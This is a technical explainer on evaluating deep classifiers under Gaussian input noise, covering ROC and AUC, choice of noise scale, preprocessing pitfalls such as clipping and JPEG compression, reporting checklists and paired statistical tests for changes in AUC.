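# Testing deep classifiers with Gaussian input noise, and what a stable ROC curve shows

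## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, for example chest X-rays into those with and without a collapsed lung. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that learned the sorting from labelled examples. Its developers normally report how well it does on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs not used in training. Inputs in real use are often messier than the test set, because sensors are noisy and measurements contain errors. A Gaussian input-noise test gives a rough idea of how much this matters by adding random errors from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the test inputs and checking how much worse the classifier does.

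The test replaces each test input x with x + ξ, where ξ is a random draw from N(0, σ²I), and compares performance with and without ξ, keeping the label and the trained model the same. Here x is a list of numbers called features, such as pixel brightnesses or voltages, and N(0, σ²I) means that every feature gets its own independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Such noise is called isotropic because it has the same σ in every feature, and σ is called the noise scale. The effect of a given σ depends on the feature's range. An error of 0.2 is negligible for a feature that ranges over thousands but large for one that ranges from 0 to 0.1. Testers therefore often standardise the features, rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that σ = 0.2 means a fifth of the feature's usual spread.

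The test meant here keeps the model fixed and adds noise only at testing, as Levene and Harris (2026) do in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. Many developers also add noise during training, which is called noise augmentation. This produces a new model, usually one that handles noise better. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, describe noise augmentation as the standard remedy. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that in experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, making only 5% of the training images noisy substantially cut the model's loss (the error measure that training reduces) on a fully noisy test set. A good result on the noise test may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model for it, so anyone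 judging the result should find out what noise the training data contained.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers output a numerical score, which is higher when the input looks more like the positive class, usually the thing the user wants to find. The user picks a threshold and labels every input that scores above it positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

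This example has six inputs, three of them positive. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below the score in that row.

| Input | Actual class | Score | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.92 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | positive | 0.81 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | negative | 0.64 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D | positive | 0.55 | 1/3 | 1 |
| E | negative | 0.30 | 2/3 | 1 |
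| F | negative | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score. As the threshold falls, each positive it passes moves the curve up by a third, and each negative moves the curve right by a third. The resulting staircase goes up twice, right once, up once, and right twice.

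The AUC is the area under this curve. Three vertical strips make up that area, each 1/3 wide, with heights 2/3, 1 and 1. The AUC is therefore 1/3 × (2/3 + 1 + 1) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

We can also get the AUC by pairing every positive with every negative and counting the pairs in which the positive has the higher score. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order, because D, a positive, scores 0.55 and C, a negative, scores 0.64, so the AUC is again 8/9. (A tie would count as half.) The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve belongs to one negative, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of positives that scored higher than that negative. Adding up the strips therefore counts the correctly ordered pairs. Hanley and McNeil explain the AUC this way for medical images in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982),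 as the chance that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Since the AUC counts pairs, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring all six scores gives roughly 0.85, 0.66, 0.41, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The order is the same, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't change, but the decisions can. With the threshold at 0.5, the original scores make A, B, C and D positive, while the squared scores make only A and B positive.

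Suppose a tester adds noise to the six inputs and runs the classifier again. The new scores are 0.88 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.66 for C, 0.58 for D, 0.35 for E and 0.10 for F. Every score has changed, some by a lot, but only one more pair is out of order, because C now outscores B as well as D. The AUC drops from 8/9 to 7/9. Six inputs are too few for this test, since a single swap lowers the AUC by 0.11. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives there are a million pairs, and one swap changes the AUC by only one millionth.

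Noise tends to shift scores as well as change their order, which is one reason testers favor the AUC. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) argues for using the AUC to test detectors of faked speech because accuracy depends on one fixed threshold, while the AUC shows whether the ranking holds up as the noise gets louder.

### Why people run it

The test takes little computation. A tester only has to feed in inputs and read the output scores, and each new draw of noise requires one more pass over the test set. The test doesn't need gradients, the derivatives that measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. Levene and Harris treat the network as a black box, and point out that their method therefore also works for other kinds of machine-learning model.

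Gaussian noise also resembles errors in real instruments, such as the small random fluctuations that heat causes in the electronics of X-ray detectors. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, imitated these fluctuations by adding Gaussian noise to chest X-rays, after training their classifiers on clean images. They scaled pixel brightness to run from 0 to 1 and raised σ in steps from 0.1 to 1.0. Two of their tasks had nearly equal AUCs on clean images but very different ones under heavy noise. Telling a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from a partly deflated one (atelectasis) had a clean AUC of 0.737, and telling fluid around the lungs (effusion) from fluid inside them (edema) had 0.740. At σ = 1.0, the first had fallen by 0.123 and the second by 0.462.

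In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). To imitate poor electrode contact, they added noise with σ equal to 0.2 of each lead's standard deviation. They measured macro F1, which scores the yes-or-no decisions for each diagnosis and averages the scores. On PTB-XL, a large public dataset, the score of a standard network, ResNet1D, fell only from 72.22 to 71.80. Another network, Inception1D, lost about one point on PTB-XL but 13 on a second dataset with the same σ. A noise result therefore applies to a particular model and dataset, and a tester can't assume that a result from one hospital's recordings will hold for another's.

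Jia and colleagues also tested a slow wave that imitates the effect of breathing, and ResNet1D fell to 30.39 on PTB-XL. The comparison with noise isn't quite fair, because the wave was about three and a half times as large and the usual filtering would have removed it. Still, someone who had seen only the noise result would not have expected this drop.

### Three different questions

People use the word "robust" for answers to at least three questions, and the noise test addresses only one of them directly.

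The test measures whether the model tolerates typical random error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, frame this in terms of the classifier's error set, which is the set of all inputs it gets wrong. A tester can estimate how likely a randomly noisy input is to land outside the error set by drawing noise and counting. The AUC version of the test estimates how likely the classifier is to rank noisy inputs correctly.

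An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen using knowledge of the model or queries to it, in order to cause an error. In the terms of Ford and colleagues, whether one exists depends on the distance from a clean input to the nearest point of the error set, however little of the space that set occupies. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, draw the same contrast between searching for the change that raises the loss most and estimating how likely a random change is to cause an error. They think the second is closer to what happens in a clinic, which seems right as long as nobody is trying to fool the system. But a low chance of error under random noise can't rule out a nearby point that causes an error, because random draws may almost never go in its direction.

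The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarially perturbed inputs. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (2022), by Stein and colleagues, tests this in particle physics on a jet tagger, a classifier that identifies which kind of particle started a spray of debris in a collider. The paper compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, both with an AUC of about 0.76 on clean data. Both were attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. The ordinary version lost 21% of its performance and the adversarially trained one lost 8.2%, a difference that their clean AUCs did not show. Stein's earlier thesis, *Investigation of robustness of b-Tagging algorithms for the CMS Experiment* (2021), applied both random noise and gradient-based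 changes to a tagger, so their effects can be compared on one model.

A new hospital or sensor changes a model's inputs in ways that have little to do with independent random errors, so a noise test may not show whether the model will work there. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained event detectors on data from earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and vibrating machinery. All of them had an AUC of about 0.99 on clean data. When Kurosawa added Gaussian noise with nearly 1.8 times the power of the signal, the convolutional detectors dropped to between 0.532 and 0.572, barely better than guessing, while a more elaborate design scored 0.939. The noise test thus separated models that had looked identical on clean data. But training on two of the sources and testing on the third failed until the detector had some labelled examples from the new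 source. Earthquakes and machinery are very different, though, and a move between two similar hospitals should be easier.

*Peak-Detector* (2026) describes a model that finds heartbeats in signals from the body. With Gaussian noise, the model's average error in heart rate rose from 0.86 to 2.99 beats per minute at the highest σ. The paper presents this as a stress test that doesn't replace trials in daily life, where people move and change posture, and sensors slip.

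### When noise changes the right answer

The test keeps the original label for every noisy input, so it assumes that the noise hasn't changed the right answer. Ford and colleagues state this assumption and note that it is common in work on random corruptions, meaning damage to an input that no adversary chose. The assumption is usually safe for small σ but can fail for large σ. In *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026), handwritten digits stay mostly readable at σ = 0.1, but a person can barely identify them at σ = 1.0. It makes little sense to mark the classifier wrong on a digit that nobody can identify.

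Some features break the assumption at any σ. Levene and Harris add noise only to numeric features and leave categories such as gender alone, because changing a category turns the record into a different one. Numeric features can also break the assumption when the label depends on a cut-off. Suppose a dataset labels a patient as feverish if the recorded temperature is above 38 °C. Adding only 0.3 °C to a reading of 37.8 °C makes the original label wrong.

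In other cases, noise leaves the label true but weakens the evidence for it. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a search for planets with unusual amounts of carbon dioxide in their atmospheres, using the light that passes through them. Telescope noise makes the gas harder to detect without changing the planet. For one detection method, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.791 as the noise rose from 10 to 50 parts per million. Most of that fall came from the method rather than from lost information, because another method, which used a compressed version of the same noisy data, fell only from 0.996 to 0.954.

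The same caution applies to the X-ray results of Jiu and colleagues. At σ = 1.0 the noise is as large as the whole range from black to white, and they describe their highest levels as stress tests. A large fall in AUC at those levels may be weak evidence about the classifier. But lost information can only pull the AUC down towards 0.5, and the AUC on the effusion and edema task fell by 0.462, from 0.740 to about 0.28. At that level the classifiers were ranking most pairs the wrong way round, which illegible images alone don't explain.

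## Choosing the noise and applying it correctly

The best way to choose σ is to measure an error that the classifier's inputs will contain. A sensor's data sheet may list this error. If a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the tester can use σ = 0.2 °C for that feature. Many data sheets instead give a range, such as ±0.4 °C, and the tester has to find out what it means. If 95% of readings fall inside the range, σ is about 0.2 °C. If the range is a guaranteed maximum, it doesn't determine σ on its own.

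Repeat measurements are often more reliable. The tester measures the same thing twice, records the difference, and repeats this many times. Each difference contains two errors, so the standard deviation of the differences is √2 times σ. If it is 0.28 °C, σ is about 0.2 °C. The conditions should match those of real use. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) notes that raising a camera's ISO setting, its sensitivity to light, also adds noise. Repeat photographs taken in good light would therefore underestimate σ for a camera that works at night.

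Recorded test inputs already contain noise from the sensor that produced them. The variances of independent errors add, so adding noise with σ = 0.2 °C to readings from the thermometer above gives a total σ of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 °C, which imitates a worse thermometer than the one in use. To imitate a thermometer with σ = 0.5 °C, the tester should add noise with σ = √(0.5² − 0.2²) = 0.46 °C.

Physicists often train classifiers on simulated data, and they can then choose σ from the disagreement between simulation and real data. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the simulation and 1.05 in the data. Adding noise with σ = √(1.05² − 1²) = 0.32 to the simulated feature raises its standard deviation to 1.05. It can't correct a difference in the mean, because the noise has mean 0.

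Each feature ideally gets its own σ. Stein used one σ for all the standardised features of a jet tagger, and found that σ = 0.02 was far too much for one of them, a measure of how clearly a particle's track misses the collision point. The noise removed most of the shape of that feature's distribution, leaving little more than a difference in mean between the kinds of jet. This can happen when extreme values inflate a feature's standard deviation, because even 2% of that standard deviation is then wide compared with the narrow peak where most values lie. Stein recommends setting the noise limits from each feature's measured uncertainty.

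### Why one value of σ is not enough

Even a well-measured σ is only an estimate, so it's better to test a grid of values around it. For the thermometer, the grid might be 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 °C. A single value may be too small to affect any model or so large that every model fails, and neither result helps in choosing between them. The ends of the grid are also useful for checking the code. The smallest nonzero noise should give almost the same AUC as clean inputs, and the largest should clearly lower it. If the largest doesn't, the noise may never have reached the model.

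The most destructive noise levels are useful for this check but not for judging the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduces ImageNet-C, a public benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs, each at five severities. *SwordBench* (2026) uses these images to test methods for steering image models, but leaves out the highest severity because the object is often no longer visible. Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that links images to text, from severity 3, so the remaining levels still covered the range where performance starts to fall.

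### Units and the length of the noise

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, many programs rescale this to run from 0 to 1, and many networks take standardised features. Dividing σ by 255 converts it from the 0 to 255 scale to the 0 to 1 scale. Dividing the result by the feature's standard deviation on the 0 to 1 scale then converts it to standardised units. The feature's mean doesn't matter, because subtracting it shifts the clean and noisy values equally.

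*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tests σ from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, which only makes sense on the 0 to 255 scale. Jiu and colleagues test σ from 0.1 to 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale. Their maximum is two and a half times as high, even though the numbers are smaller. Cavey and colleagues give the variance, σ², which is 0.05 in one example. Anyone who reads that as σ will add less than a quarter of the intended noise. The table converts all of these, assuming the feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

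| Noise | σ, pixels 0 to 255 | σ, pixels 0 to 1 | σ, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, lowest | 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Same, highest | 100 | 0.39 | 1.57 |
| Jiu and colleagues, lowest | 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Same, highest | 255 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Cavey and colleagues, variance 0.05 | 57 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

σ describes the error in one feature. The size of the whole change to an input is the length of the noise vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Each squared error averages σ², so n of them add up to about nσ², and the typical length is σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so n = 3,072. With σ = 0.1, as Ford and colleagues calculate, the typical length is about 5.54. Almost every draw comes close to this figure, because with so many features the large and small errors balance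 out. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same σ gives a length of about 39.

The difference between per-feature size and total length matters when comparing random noise with other perturbations. An FGSM step that moves every feature by ε has length ε√n, so it is about as long as Gaussian noise with σ = ε. But many papers on adversarial perturbations state the total length. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with a total length of 0.1 is about 55 times shorter than noise with σ = 0.1.

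### Additive, multiplicative and correlated noise

The basic test uses additive noise, which has the same σ whether the feature's value is large or small. This suits thermal noise in an X-ray detector. Other instruments have errors that grow with the quantity they measure, which multiplicative noise imitates. It replaces a value p with p(1 + σz), where z is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here σ is a unitless fraction, so σ = 0.1 means a typical error of 10%. Multiplicative noise leaves values of zero unchanged.

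Nguyen, Weitekamp and colleagues (2018), in *Topology classification with deep learning to improve real-time event selection*, used multiplicative noise to test a classifier for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The collider produces far more collisions than can be recorded, and the classifier helps decide which to keep. For each collision, its inputs are a list of up to 801 particles and 14 summary quantities calculated from them. The classifier was trained on simulations, so the physicists imitated real data by adding noise to the particles' momenta, with σ equal to 10% of each value. They then recalculated the summary quantities from the noisy particle data.

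Nguyen and colleagues measured signal efficiency, the true positive rate for collisions that produce a pair of top quarks. With the false positive rate (which they call the background contamination rate) held at 5.2%, the noise lowered the efficiency from 99.0% to 97.6%. They describe this drop as slight, but it means the classifier missed 2.4% of the wanted collisions instead of 1.0%. The drop was larger at stricter settings, from 95.0% to 90.9% at a false positive rate of 0.7% and from 90.0% to 83.5% at 0.2%. They don't derive the 10% from a measured disagreement, and they say the classifier would need a fuller study with real data before use.

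A smaller study from January 2026, *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026), applied the same kind of noise to jets. Glowacki trained two versions of a network to distinguish gluon jets from W boson jets. One version had a training penalty for changing its output when the whole jet was rotated or set moving at a different speed, since the laws of physics are the same in both cases. The clean AUCs were almost equal, 0.985 with the penalty and 0.9875 without. When Glowacki smeared the momentum of each particle in the jet, the version with the penalty lost less AUC across the range of σ. The comparison used only the best of three training runs for each version, so some of the gap could be chance.

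This network takes the logarithm of each momentum as an input. Since log(p(1 + σz)) = log p + log(1 + σz), and the last term is close to σz for small σ, multiplicative noise on the momentum is nearly the same as additive noise on the logarithm. This approximation is poor when σ is large. At σ = 0.5, about 2% of draws make the momentum negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. Jets in this dataset have up to 32 particles, and about half of the jets with all 32 would contain at least one such draw. A tester who uses a large σ has to decide how to handle these values and report that choice.

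Both kinds of noise usually give each feature its own independent error, and independent errors partly cancel when a model adds features up. If 100 particles have equal momenta, each with an independent 10% error, their total is off by only about 1%. A badly calibrated detector could raise or lower all the momenta together by 10%, and the total would be off by 10% too. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* lists miscalibration among the faults of detector simulations, so independent noise may be too mild a substitute for these faults.

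Correlated noise simulates errors that features share. A simple way to generate it is to draw one random number c for the whole input and one number z for each feature, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add σ(√ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · z) to each feature. Every feature still has noise of standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the error in the average of n features is then σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For 100 features, this is 0.10σ with independent noise and 0.33σ with a correlation of only 0.1. If a model relies on the difference between two features, however, correlation reduces the effect of the noise because the shared error cancels out.

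### What happens to the noise before it reaches the model

Software usually changes an input several times before the network receives it, and each step can change the noise.

Normalisation is the easiest step to get wrong. Suppose the tester wants noise with σ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the software standardises each feature by dividing by 0.25. Noise added before this step has σ = 0.4 in standardised units when it reaches the network. If the tester adds noise with σ = 0.1 after this step, the network gets a quarter of the intended noise. Adding it afterwards works if the tester converts σ to 0.4. The software should also keep using the mean and standard deviation from the clean training data, as Stein did. If it recalculates them from the noisy inputs, it divides by a larger standard deviation and shrinks the real differences between inputs.

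Clipping sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. This can be realistic, since real sensors have limits too, but it makes the noise smaller than the stated σ. For a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 with σ = 1.0, clipping turns about 62% of draws into pure black or pure white, and the standard deviation of the actual change is only 0.43. On a black pixel, clipping sets every negative error to 0, so the noise brightens the pixel by 0.4σ on average instead of having mean 0. An X-ray with a large black background will become lighter overall, and the classifier may be reacting to the change in brightness.

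Rounding to 8 bits (whole numbers from 0 to 255) can delete weak noise. With σ = 0.1 on that scale, noise changes a pixel only if it exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, so almost no pixels change. With σ = 1, about 62% do. If results stay the same at the weakest noise levels tested, rounding may therefore be the reason. Some software also fails to clip values before converting them to 8 bits, so −3 can wrap around to 253, which turns a black pixel almost white.

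Resizing an image after adding noise averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels part of the noise. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels across by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts σ to a quarter. To imitate a noisy camera, a tester should add the noise before resizing, as the camera would, and expect a milder effect than the original σ suggests. Results can also differ between image sizes for other reasons. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that tests on 32 × 32 images don't predict how well models handle the same damage on larger ones.

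### Saving noisy images as compressed files

The biggest known effect of this kind comes from JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, and noise consists largely of fine detail. The released ImageNet-C images are JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, a standard image classifier, on the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. When they added the noise in memory with the benchmark's own code, without JPEG compression, the network classified 57% of the images correctly. On the released files it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

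This network had trained on images with Gaussian noise, which seems to explain much of the drop. Averaged over all five severities, its accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 67.5% in memory to 40.3% on the files. An Inception v3 trained without noise fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Noise augmentation appeared to raise accuracy by 27 percentage points in memory but by less than 4 on the files. The network had probably learned to handle uncompressed noise specifically, and compression changed the noise enough to remove most of the benefit.

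Later work supports the finding but doesn't repeat the 57% and 10% comparison. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares many ImageNet models and scores the in-memory and saved versions separately, because compression can change accuracy significantly. Its in-memory versions come from new code, which may explain some of the differences it finds. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also ran both versions and "sometimes" found significant discrepancies. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which one network lost far more than the other. The 57% and 10% figures are best read as an extreme case of a real effect.

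Saving noisy inputs to a file can change the noise. Testers can avoid this by adding the noise in memory or by saving the inputs in a format that preserves their exact values. If the classifier will receive JPEGs in real use, testers should add the noise before compressing the image, because a camera's sensor noise also arises before compression.

### Features that should not get ordinary noise

Some features have only discrete values, so adding a small random error gives an impossible value. A jet can contain three tracks or four, but not 3.02. Rounding the noisy value to a whole number doesn't solve this, because small errors then have no effect, and larger ones raise the count to four when the other features have no data for a fourth track. Stein's tagger has 67 input features, and Stein added no noise to five of them, four counts and one category.

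Missing values need the same care. Many of the tagger's features describe a particular track, such as the sixth, and a jet with only five tracks has no value for them. Stein filled these gaps with a placeholder just below the feature's lowest real value. Noise could push the placeholder into the range of real values, where it would look like a real measurement. Stein therefore added no noise to the placeholders, and suggests marking them with a separate yes-or-no flag, which is safer than recognising them by their exact value. A more realistic disturbance would turn some real values into missing ones, as a detector fault might.

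Leaving these features alone has a drawback, because about two thirds of the jets have missing values. The share of missing values also differs between classes. For example, the distance a short-lived particle flew before it decayed is missing for 23% of the jets from b quarks, which the tagger looks for, but for 77% of the jets from light quarks and gluons. Noise on this feature therefore changes most of the positives and few of the negatives. The resulting AUC depends on this imbalance as well as on the model's sensitivity, and Stein warns that performance could drop further if all the inputs varied.

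Some testers also cap the change relative to the original value. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* limits its FGSM steps to 25% of a feature's value, on the grounds that physicists would easily notice larger distortions. The same cap on random noise would make σ misleading. If a feature has a value of 0.2 and the noise has σ = 0.5, the cap limits the change to 0.05, a tenth of σ, and clips 92% of the draws. A feature with a value of 0 never changes, while one with a value of 100 gets the full noise.

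The cap also depends on where the scale puts its zero. At 2 °C, a cap of a quarter of the value allows a change of half a degree, but the same temperature is about 275 kelvin, and a quarter of that allows a change of 69 degrees. As σ grows, more features reach their caps and the noise stops growing. The curve of AUC against σ then levels off, which looks like robustness even if the model is not robust. If a cap is necessary, the tester should plot AUC against the standard deviation of the noise after capping.

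### What a report should state

Someone who wants to repeat the test or judge its result needs to know:

- the value of σ and its units, whether the number is a standard deviation or a variance, and each feature's standard deviation if the features are standardised;
- the measurement or assumption behind σ, and any noise that the test inputs already contained;
- the formula for the noise, including any correlation between features;
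- the point at which the tester added the noise, and every later step, such as normalisation, clipping, rounding, resizing and compression, with the image size and file format;
- the features that got no noise, how common missing values are in each class, and any caps;
- whether the tester recalculated features that depend on noisy ones;
- the standard deviation of the actual change at the model's input, for each σ in the grid;
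- the number of random draws per input, the random seed, and whether every model received the same draws;
- the software and its version, because two programs can implement the same noise differently;
- any noise in the training data, and the steps that the training images went through after the developer added it.

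## Measuring the change, and what AUC alone hides

The AUC can stay the same while a classifier raises many more false alarms or changes its decision on hundreds of inputs. A few more measurements will detect these changes, and they take almost no extra computation because they use the same scores. The procedure below needs a threshold t, chosen before the test, and K draws of noise at each σ. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

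```
s0 = score(x) for every test input x
record AUC, TPR at the chosen FPR, and TPR and FPR at t

for each σ in the grid:
    for k = 1 to K:
        s = score(x + ξ) for every x, with a new ξ for each x
        from s, record:
            AUC
            TPR at the chosen FPR (find a new threshold)
            TPR and FPR at t
        from s and s0, record:
            flip rate: share of inputs that changed sides of t
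            score displacement: mean of (s - s0) and of |s - s0|,
                each divided by the standard deviation of s0
    report the mean and spread of each measure over the K draws

save every score with its input, class, σ and k
```

When comparing several models, the tester should give them all the same noisy inputs, so that no model gets an easier draw.

The procedure records the true positive rate both at a fixed false positive rate and at the original threshold t. For the first, the tester finds a new threshold using the noisy negatives, so the result shows how well the classifier could do if someone retuned it for noisy inputs. The rates at t show how it performs without retuning.

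Score displacement is most useful when calculated separately for positives and negatives. The mean of s − s0 shows whether noise pushes a class's scores up or down, and the mean of |s − s0| shows how far individual scores move. Dividing either mean by the standard deviation of the clean scores allows comparison between models that score on different scales. Levene and Harris use a similar measure, the mean squared difference between the clean and noisy outputs. Their method assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Some models use random numbers while scoring, and for these the tester should also score the clean inputs twice to see how much the scores change without added noise.

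### Averaging the AUCs or the scores

The K draws give K AUC values, and the usual summary is their mean. Averaging each input's K scores first and then calculating one AUC gives a different and usually higher number.

Suppose the clean scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. For two normal distributions, the AUC is Φ(d/√(v₁ + v₂)), where d is the difference between the means, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value is below z. The clean AUC is therefore Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. If input noise adds an independent error with standard deviation 1 to every score, both variances rise to 2 and the AUC falls to Φ(2/√4) = 0.841. Averaging ten noisy scores for each input reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.1, which gives an AUC of Φ(2/√2.2) = 0.911. With 100 draws the AUC would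 be 0.920, and the noise would appear to have almost no effect.

The averaged scores describe a different classifier, which measures every input ten times and combines the results. Some devices work this way, and 0.911 is the right figure for them if the errors in the ten measurements are independent. The right figure for a device that takes one measurement is 0.841.

The mean over draws can hide an occasional bad draw. Levene and Harris calculate the error separately for each draw and report the level that 95% of draws stay below. A tester can do the same with the AUC by reporting the level that 95% of draws stay above, but this takes hundreds of draws, because ten draws give very little information about the worst 5%.

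### How certain is a change in AUC?

A different test set would have given a slightly different AUC, even without noise. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation. With n₊ positives, n₋ negatives and an AUC of A, the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋).

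Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions, but Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) are usually good approximations.

For an AUC of 0.947 with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.0052, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.937 to 0.957. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs.

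Suppose noise lowers this AUC by 0.007, to 0.940. Both AUCs come from the same inputs, so a test set with many hard cases lowers both, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.0024 and the 95% interval for the fall is 0.002 to 0.012, so the fall is small but unlikely to be chance. If the AUCs came from separate test sets, the standard error would be 0.0076, and a fall of this size could easily be chance.

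The correlation between two ROC curves can affect the statistical significance of a change in AUC more than the size of the change does. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a software package for comparing ROC curves, and try it on a score that predicts how patients recover from a brain haemorrhage. One way of smoothing the ROC curve lowered the AUC by 5.1 percentage points, and another by 1.5. The smaller change was more significant (p = 0.0000006, against 0.0006) because that smoothed curve was more closely correlated with the original.

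DeLong's test is a standard paired comparison of AUCs. For each positive, the tester calculates the share of negatives with lower scores, and for each negative, the share of positives with higher scores. Averaging either set of shares gives the AUC. The tester does this for the clean and noisy scores, then subtracts the shares to get one change per input. The squared standard error of the change in AUC is the variance of these changes among the positives divided by the number of positives, plus the variance among the negatives divided by the number of negatives.

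The paired bootstrap is slower but works for any measure. The tester builds a new test set by picking inputs at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between clean and noisy performance. The tester repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the differences as the uncertainty. Each input's clean score and all its noisy scores have to stay together, or the benefit of pairing is lost. If a patient contributed several images, the tester should resample patients rather than images. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses the paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and DeLong's method as a check. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test for the AUC and the paired bootstrap for measures that depend on a threshold, such as the true positive rate.

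The simplest bootstrap interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled values. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval adjusts for bias and skew. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa intervals for the AUC contained the true value more often than percentile intervals did at every sample size it tested.

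A common mistake is to count noise draws as extra inputs. Thirty draws on each of 2,000 inputs give 60,000 scores, but if those 2,000 inputs are unusual, more draws won't help. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measure the effect of a similar mistake in cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts and uses each in turn as the test set. They compared pairs of models that were equally good by design, so a sound test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The usual tests did so about 19% of the time after one round of cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds on the same data. Any finite dataset slightly favours one model by chance, and repeating cross-validation on it makes that chance advantage look like strong evidence. These percentages don't carry over to noise draws, which don't involve retraining,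 but the same reasoning applies.

A statistically insignificant fall doesn't show that the noise is harmless, since a small test set can miss a large effect. The tester should decide in advance how large a fall would matter and then check whether the whole confidence interval is below that threshold. *Toward AI epidemiology* plans a test of this kind, called a non-inferiority test. In the example above, the interval reaches 0.012, so the tester couldn't rule out a fall of 0.01.

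### Very low false positive rates

Some users can accept very few false positives, so only the far left of the ROC curve matters to them, and very little data determines its shape there. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test set with 10,000 negatives has only ten above the threshold, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate. The true positive rate is uncertain too, because the threshold depends on the scores of a few unusual negatives.

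Even a huge test set can contain too few negatives for measurements at very low false positive rates. In *Robust Quantum Machine Learning for Collider Event Selection under Detector Variability*, Brown, Spannowsky and Williams (2026) tested classifiers that help a particle collider decide which collisions to record. They compared true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a level relevant to real colliders. At that rate, only about eight of the 813,652 negatives in their test set score above the threshold.

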